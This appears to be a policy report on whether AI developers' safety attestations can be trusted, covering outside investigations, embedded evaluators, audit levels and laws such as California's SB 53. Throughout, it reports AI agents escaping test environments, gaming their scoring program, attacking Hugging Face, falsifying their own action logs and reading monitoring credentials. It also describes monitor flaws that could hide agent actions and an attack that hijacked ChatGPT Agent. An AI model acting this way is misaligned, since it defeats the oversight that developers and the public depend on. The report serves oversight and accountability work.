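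Developers' promises to detect escapes by AI agents may become more useful than promises to prevent them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security controls alone would solve the problem. If so, an honest developer can't attest that its isolation will hold, but it can still attest to how fast it would notice and stop an escape, provided that the agents haven't interfered with its monitoring. In July, agents at OpenAI read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors.

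### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, an evaluation non-profit, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis.

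The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents had received tasks they could not complete as instructed and were looking for ways to trick the program that scored them. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked.

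This was a real check on OpenAI's account, but it covered a limited set of questions. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The agreed scope also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended, how well the company had investigated, and whether its planned repairs would work. A relying party would want to know these things when deciding whether to trust OpenAI's test environments. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims.

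The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence, because they could not search its infrastructure directly or run the unreleased model behind most of the attack. The first set of about 285 transcripts was too narrow, and the extra data that OpenAI later supplied led them to expand and revise their report significantly. The report would have been considerably weaker if they had stopped after the first two days. They then tested how complete the data was by choosing 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, however, so they believed they had only a little over 90% of the activity itself.

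Nobody could read so many long transcripts in six days, so the investigators left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The investigators caught errors in the analysis, including one that left out a large amount of data, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained short passages in which agents falsified the record of their own actions. The falsifications the investigators found were obvious experiments, but they show that a developer's logs may not be a reliable basis for an attestation if the logged system can alter them.

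OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They admit that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

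Anthropic took longer to arrange an outside review. It said in July that it was discussing one with METR, and a month later Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described the review as planned. In the meantime, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests, for which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

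### Candour or weak control

These incidents are public largely because the developers described them. Their disclosures are some evidence that they will admit to failures, and some evidence that they can't control their systems. These two inferences matter for different decisions. Anthropic's account gives a relying party more reason to believe what Anthropic says about its next failure, but less reason to assume that its test environments are secure.

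How much a disclosure shows about candour depends on whether the truth would have come out anyway. OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes, and its investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they had reconstructed more than 17,000 events, but they still hadn't identified the model responsible. Anthropic had a better chance of keeping its incidents secret, because the organisations it reached hadn't noticed them. Its disclosure is probably the stronger evidence of candour, although OpenAI's announcement had made awkward questions more likely.

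A developer can be open about the facts and still interpret them generously. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the model behave as intended, and listed several ways they compared well with OpenAI's. Yet one of its models had kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anyone relying on a developer's attestations should give more weight to the dates and actions in its first account than to its explanation of them.

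Counting public incidents can be misleading. Suppose one developer has 10 failures in a year, detects 80% of them and discloses every one it detects. Another has 40 failures, detects 10% and discloses half of those. The public record would show eight failures for the first and two for the second, so a marketplace that chose the developer with fewer public incidents would pick the one with four times as many failures.

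The events of 2026 suggest this risk is real. Within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's incidents had happened months earlier, and it found them only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Developers that have reported no incidents may have better controls, or they may not have looked. A marketplace can ask them how many test runs they have reviewed since July, what period those runs cover, and who checked the results.

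A relying party should also be careful about how it responds to the answers. Disclosure already has consequences for developers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week that the company published its technical report. If relying parties refuse access to every developer that reports a failure, developers will have a strong reason not to search their records. A better policy would be to restrict access to whatever failed until someone has verified the repair, and to reserve the harshest treatment for developers that concealed a failure they knew about or had stopped looking for failures.

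## What outside evaluators can establish

Few relying parties could verify a developer's repair themselves. A cloud marketplace can send prompts to a model like any customer, but it can't read the developer's alerts, question its engineers, or test the model with the filter off. Outside evaluators can sometimes do these things, and in late 2026 some of them moved into developers' offices. Their findings usually deserve more trust than an attestation, but how much more depends on what the developer lets them see and publish.

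### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed grading audits of AI developers on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's access and methods can support.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Main methods | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its API, some internal documents, written statements by the company | Private tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Already |
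| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, red-teaming with safeguards removed, comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, any process or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Perhaps early 2027 |
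| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, sites and staff at short notice | Several independent teams, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | Perhaps late 2027 |

AAL-1 auditors take the company's representations, meaning formal statements by its staff, largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level. METR used unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Much of this evidence was the company's own account, so an AAL-1 auditor partly repeats the developer's attestation under its own name.

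AAL-2 auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can catch a developer that reports only its best test results, but they assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical of the rest. AAL-3 auditors can detect most concealment, though Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on them when the stakes are very high. Only AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even if a well-funded developer takes every opportunity to cheat, which is the standard countries expect when they verify arms control treaties.

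The levels mostly rank audits by how well they withstand deception, so a relying party that doubts a developer's ability but not its honesty may not need the highest ones. AAL-2 auditors can find sloppy practice, basic security failures, and gaps between what a policy requires and what staff do. For example, they could have found the open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests if they had happened to sample that part of the company. No level guarantees that auditors will anticipate attacks that nobody has invented yet.

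Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In the marketplace example, an audit was worth up to 4.6 units per decision. If a unit were worth $100,000, the marketplace could justify spending up to $460,000, which might buy an AAL-1 audit but not an AAL-2 audit. But twenty relying parties facing the same decision could split the cost of a $1 million audit and pay $50,000 each.

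An audit can also show that a developer's argument is weak without showing that its conclusion is wrong. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument, using some non-public material, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk may still have been low, but a relying party that had become more confident because of Anthropic's argument should have lowered its confidence to about its earlier level.

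### Correct findings that mislead

An auditor can be right about one system and still leave readers with a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means judging the whole from only a part or a simplified picture. They describe four ways it happens.

Portfolio blindness is the mistake of auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer may run dozens of versions of a model, including research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor conversations were a gap of this kind.

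Configuration drift occurs when the system in use no longer matches the one that was audited. The audit's result may no longer apply if engineers later relax a filter's threshold or give the model a new tool, even if the model is unchanged.

A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in one chat may answer six harmless-looking fragments of it in separate chats. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even if the model has worrying tendencies.

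The last form concerns the security of the model's weights, which a developer may store carelessly even if it protects its public interface well. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any filter, however well the filter had performed in the audit.

Generalizing from one audited system to a whole company can lead to large errors, even when each system is probably protected. Suppose a developer has ten routes into its models, each with an independent 95% chance of being properly protected. If an auditor examines one route and proves it is protected, the chance that the other nine all are too is 0.95^9, or about 63%. A marketplace that offers only the audited route can rely on this result, but an insurer that covers the whole company needs evidence about the other nine.

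Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess mainly the company as a whole, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a step toward this. Participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than whenever a company releases a model. The participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so readers see only part of what METR learned.

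### Outside tests of safeguards

Most outside testing has measured what models can do, and Brundage and colleagues found that tests of safeguards were comparatively rare. OpenAI, for example, arranged outside assessments of GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive, and carry out cyberattacks. These results help a relying party estimate the loss if safeguards fail, but not how likely the safeguards are to fail.

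Government institutes have done some of the more useful work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint projects with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, which included red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. In the most detailed example, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI at first thought that other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them.

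After further analysis, CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during that session and impersonate the user on other websites. If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, it would have reported the two flaws as harmless. At a 50% success rate, an attacker who could make five independent attempts without anyone noticing would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

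Evaluators have also tested whether a developer would notice its own models misbehaving. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, though OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

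OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches when they published their summary in October. Their results covered the monitoring system only as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI had been expanding it since. The pilot is good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps that summer, but weak evidence about its monitoring in the autumn.

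### What a test says about enforcement capacity

Knowing how long testers took to break a safeguard is much more useful than knowing only whether they broke it. Suppose the marketplace thinks expert testers would take 200 hours on average to break a strong biology filter and 10 hours to break a weak one. If the testers are equally likely to succeed in any hour, the chance that a filter survives t hours is e^(−t/T), where T is the average time to break it. A strong filter would have about a 90% chance of surviving 20 hours of testing, and a weak one about 14%.

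The marketplace begins with the probability of 0.82 that it reached after the honest attestation. Treating "working" as "strong", Bayes' rule gives these results.

| Result of the outside test | Probability that the filter is strong |
|---|---|
| Testers break it after 1 hour | 0.20 |
| Testers break it after 20 hours | 0.61 |
| Testers give up after 20 hours without breaking it | 0.97 |
| Testers break it after 60 hours | 0.99 |

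A filter that testers broke only after 60 hours offers better evidence of quality than one they failed to break in 20, because they would almost certainly have broken a weak filter much sooner. A break-in at about 32 hours would leave the probability at 0.82. A developer that reports only whether outsiders "found a vulnerability" leaves out the most useful number, which is how long they spent looking. The figures assume that the testers are as skilled as real attackers and don't overlook the same weaknesses as the developer.

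Even a strong filter will eventually fail if enough people attack it, so the marketplace also needs to know how quickly the developer closes each gap. Suppose attackers spend 1,000 hours a month on a filter that takes 200 hours to break. They will find about five gaps each month. If the developer takes three days to notice and close each one, an average of 0.5 will be open at any time, and the chance that none is open is about 61%. If it has the staff and tools to do this in six hours, the chance rises to about 96%.

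Outside evaluators could measure both quantities by timing each of their break-ins and using it as an unannounced drill for the developer's staff.

### Evaluators inside the developers

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works temporarily inside a developer, with access to internal systems, documents or staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him. The arrangements they announced that autumn differ considerably.

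CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe Anthropic's terms with METR. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Of the four, the AI safety group Apollo Research has described its terms in the most detail, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

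| | METR at Anthropic (15 October) | Apollo Research at OpenAI (16 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records needed to assess four agreed claims |
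| Interviews | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else who approaches it |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR can challenge in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
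| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports, with limits on what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff |

OpenAI's other three assessors have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities there. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings.

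Anthropic gives METR more freedom than it gives its other evaluators. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so it could tell a marketplace more about a biology filter than the other evaluators could, but it currently has the least freedom to publish. Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

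An evaluator's independence depends on more than whether it is paid. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR lives on donations and accepts no compensation for its work, though AI companies have given it free access to their models. Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no stake in the company and no financial dependence on it. Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is closer. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work, and he relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire refused.

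Both developers choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by CNA consider a threat to independence. Even an unpaid evaluator may want to be invited back. The pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest after researchers changed both who paid them and who appointed them. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is probably that a bank can't choose its examiner or refuse to have one.

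### When an employee's word needs the company's signature

Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it can publish the finding. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

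Such a rule makes sense because engineers can misremember or misunderstand what happened in another team, and a company would reasonably object to rumours in a published report. A formal statement is also easier to hold the company to.

But the rule may exclude the knowledge that relying parties most need. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's leaders had missed warning signs that some employees had seen. A company can't sincerely attest to something its leaders don't know. The leaders could investigate, but they might also decline to attest because they had found nothing, and readers would have trouble distinguishing that from concealment.

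A refusal is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose half of employees' unproven claims to Apollo are true, and OpenAI attests to 30% of the true ones and none of the false ones. After a refusal, the chance that the employee's claim is true falls only from 50% to 41%. Readers who assumed that OpenAI would confirm any true claim would be far too confident that a refused claim was false. It would help if Apollo could publish how many attestations it requested and how many it received.

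### Critics, replies and three dismissals

Altman said in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several people who think the November programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

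Slack messages are useful to evaluators because people often write things there that they would leave out of a formal document. An evaluator who reads only incident reports sees only the problems that someone decided to report. Messages might show that a team noticed a problem and didn't tell anyone outside the team.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides may be right, since access to a model's training records can be detailed but limited in scope. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners, but says it doesn't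 meet Altman's pledge.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety employees, who said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Boise State Public Radio gives no explanation from OpenAI for the dismissals, and their timing alone can't show whether the employees' views played a part. Even so, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to evaluators, especially if they need the company's approval to do so.

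CNA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo can at least explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish in a timely way, and be open about redactions and limits on their access.

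### METR's November report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of what such access can produce. It assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, which affects how long any attestation about those models stays accurate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data records, computing figures, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work was separate from the embedded evaluator programme.

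METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times. One of its main pieces of evidence was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a figure of 1.9 times the earlier growth rate for that index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

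METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, but with a lot of uncertainty. Employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

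Non-public access changed the result. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times with an earlier model, and METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. METR also warned that the estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the acceleration, but automating more kinds of research could speed up progress further.

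METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was therefore true on that indicator, but METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, which someone who read only that report could not have noticed.

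Readers can check very little of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times and was not confident.

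McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since publishing the evidence could worsen the risk METR was studying, but it comes from a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month.

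A relying party that trusts METR can still learn a lot from its conclusion, but one that doesn't already trust METR has little to go on. METR contradicted Anthropic's public account, but this is limited evidence of independence because investors might welcome the news that Anthropic was progressing faster. METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, so another expert who saw it might reach a different figure.

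One remedy would be to give the unredacted report to an oversight body, as happens at AAL-3, where that body can also inspect the audit itself. Another would be to have a second evaluator review the same evidence and state publicly whether the evidence supports the first evaluator's conclusion. Neither remedy would require Anthropic to publish its secrets.

The question matters for Anthropic's safety framework, which includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the report and the framework, Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. An outsider trying to decide between Cotra's reading and Anthropic's analysis would need much of the evidence that Anthropic removed.

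### The audit gap

Some relying parties want to know that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it conceals from its developers and pursues when it can. Seth and Sankarapu argue that clean test results can't prove this kind of claim. If they're right, even unlimited publication rights wouldn't help evaluators prove it through testing.

If a model with a hidden objective passes every test as often as a model without one, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator's confidence that the model has no hidden objective then stays the same, no matter how many tests the model passes.

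Seth and Sankarapu's argument holds fully if a model hides things perfectly, but only partly if it hides them well but imperfectly. Extensive testing is useful against careless concealment. If a model gave itself away in one test in a thousand, 3,000 independent tests would expose it about 95% of the time. But an evaluator can't know the rate in advance, and a model that recognises tests might give itself away only in real use.

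The paper compares what governments and other bodies ask for with what evaluators can check. Of the 21 entries in its inventory, 17 are laws, guidelines and other instruments that at least 13 jurisdictions adopted or strengthened after 2019. The other four are included for comparison: a 2019 recommendation from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), a United Nations resolution, a vetoed Californian bill and the developers' own voluntary frameworks.

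For each entry, the audit gap is the distance between the access an evaluator would need to verify the claims the entry calls for and the access evaluators routinely get. A five-step scale measures both. At the lowest step, an evaluator can only observe a model's behaviour. The next steps add documents, then partial access to the model's internals, then full access, and finally a position inside the state's own oversight.

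Seth and Sankarapu discuss seven entries in detail and find none for which evaluators could check every claim. They judge that special access arrangements could let evaluators check the remaining claims for five of them. Singapore's testing scheme does best because it breaks its principles into specific tests that evaluators can mostly carry out, though it can't rule out deception either. California's SB 53 does worst because verifying its claims about catastrophic risk would require access that independent evaluators don't have at scale.

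These ratings reflect Seth and Sankarapu's own judgement, although they report that plausible changes to the disputed ratings don't alter the overall result. They also based their assessment of available access on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, leaving out one-off arrangements. METR's position at Anthropic goes further than those agreements. Some of the gaps would narrow if such access became routine, but so far it depends on one developer's invitation.

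At OpenAI, Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. Tests that provoke no subversion can't prove that a model is harmless, but the developer's claim becomes more plausible if training also gave the model no reason to subvert anything.

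### Looking inside the model

Evaluators can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as one that accompanies a lie. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic tests of concealment, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

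In one experiment, several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The teams with tools for studying the model's internals did markedly better than a team without access to the data. In another study, probes showed that a model's internal tendency to refuse a request dropped sharply partway through its reasoning, which an evaluator who saw only the answer would have missed.

Such results are promising, but a probe's alarms would still be hard to use when deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million responses, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Evaluators would need another way to tell which ones were real. Researchers also train probes on deception they already recognise, and an unfamiliar kind might produce a different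 pattern.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the study of model internals isn't mature enough to close the gap by itself. They propose that voluntary access agreements add evidence from probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and experiments that alter its activations to see what changes. Developers so far provide only some of this access. Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture from METR, but says it will try to share it when the stakes justify it. OpenAI lets Goodfire study model internals, but mainly for use by OpenAI's own researchers.

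### Proving which test ran on which model

A relying party may also doubt that the developer ran the reported test on the model it is selling. At AAL-2, auditors check this by comparing statistical signatures of the tested model's outputs with those of the model being sold. Secure hardware could provide stronger proof, using the same kind of sealed processor that Jin and colleagues proposed for showing that a guardrail had run.

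The developer and the auditor would load the model, the test questions and the scoring program into the sealed part of the processor. The processor would calculate a fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It would then run the test and sign a record containing the fingerprints and the score. The marketplace could compare the model's fingerprint with one from the servers that handle its customers' requests. If they matched, it would know the score belonged to the model it was offering.

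A sealed test could also ease the dispute over secrecy, because the auditor wouldn't see the model's weights and the developer wouldn't see the questions. To test a biology filter, the auditor could use dangerous prompts without giving anyone a list of them. But the test would have to include the filter as well as the model, and the servers would have to run both. Otherwise, the marketplace would have proof about only one part of the system.

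A signed test record can't show that the questions were good. The developer might also run twenty sealed tests and publish only the best result, unless the hardware kept an uneditable log of every run. Someone could also tamper with the processor. Brundage and colleagues therefore include destructive inspection of sample chips in AAL-4, a level they did not expect to be ready before late 2027.

Fingerprints would be useful even if nobody intended to cheat. An engineer at an honest developer could easily test last month's version of the filter by mistake and attest to the result. The fingerprints wouldn't match, so the marketplace would catch the error before listing the model.

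## How current laws and agreements treat developers' attestations

Most of the outside checks described in the last section took place because a developer agreed to them. A law can require developers to publish safety statements, pay for an outside check, or wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The main AI laws in the United States and Europe require statements, and some also require checks. None requires approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model.

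### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report with each new model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the report must give the results of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and disclose any involvement of outside evaluators, though a developer can comply without using any.

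The legislature had considered stricter rules, including mandatory third-party audits, as the law firm Steptoe notes. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exception for honest mistakes, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but according to DLA Piper (2025), the ban doesn't cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

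A developer that carefully tested its biology filter therefore doesn't break this rule by attesting that the filter works, even if it leaks. A developer that never tested its filter may be just as sincere, but a court could find its belief unreasonable. The exception sensibly gives developers a reason to test, but a leak is equally dangerous to outsiders whether or not the developer tested.

The exception applies only to statements. If a developer promised in its framework to filter every route into a model and its engineers missed one, the developer could owe a penalty for failing to follow the framework, even though it meant to. It could avoid that risk by promising less, so SB 53 may encourage vague frameworks. But the law requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which should make unannounced revisions like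 those Zhu documented harder to defend.

The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under 18 hours. If a false statement gained it $50 million, the developer would still profit even if the attorney general discovered and punished every lie, unless the damage to its reputation cost it more than $49 million.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Mayer Brown (2025) lists the definitions, which are narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under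 this law. Developers must also report the date of an incident but not when they first noticed it, from which the state could learn more about their ability to enforce their safeguards.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen writers led by Scott Singer, examines California's SB 53 a year after it passed. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get powers to verify their claims. It says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and settle basic questions such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. By this account, developers are already making their statements, but much of the system for checking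 them is unfinished. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the office that receives the incident reports.

That office will publish its first annual summary of incidents in 2027, so there is no official public count for the law's first year. DLA Piper notes that the summaries will be anonymous and aggregated. They could help a cloud marketplace estimate how often safeguards fail across the industry, but not identify the developers whose safeguards failed.

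### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) groups the act with SB 53 under one model of regulation, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Neither the act nor SB 53 requires an outside audit.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. Latham & Watkins (2026) point out that California and New York have no equivalent. SB 315 also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026).

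The Illinois compliance audit mainly checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework. But a compliance audit could still catch many cases in which a developer can't enforce its safeguards. For example, an auditor who compared a promise to filter all traffic with the actual traffic could have found Anthropic's unfiltered contractor conversations.

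The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save about as much as it would owe. Most large developers will probably comply anyway, because openly breaking the law would alarm customers and investors. But they have less reason to buy an audit more thorough than the law requires.

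### The European code and the White House Accord

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has such risk. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. They can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

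The code also requires signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators. Signatories can skip this step if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any.

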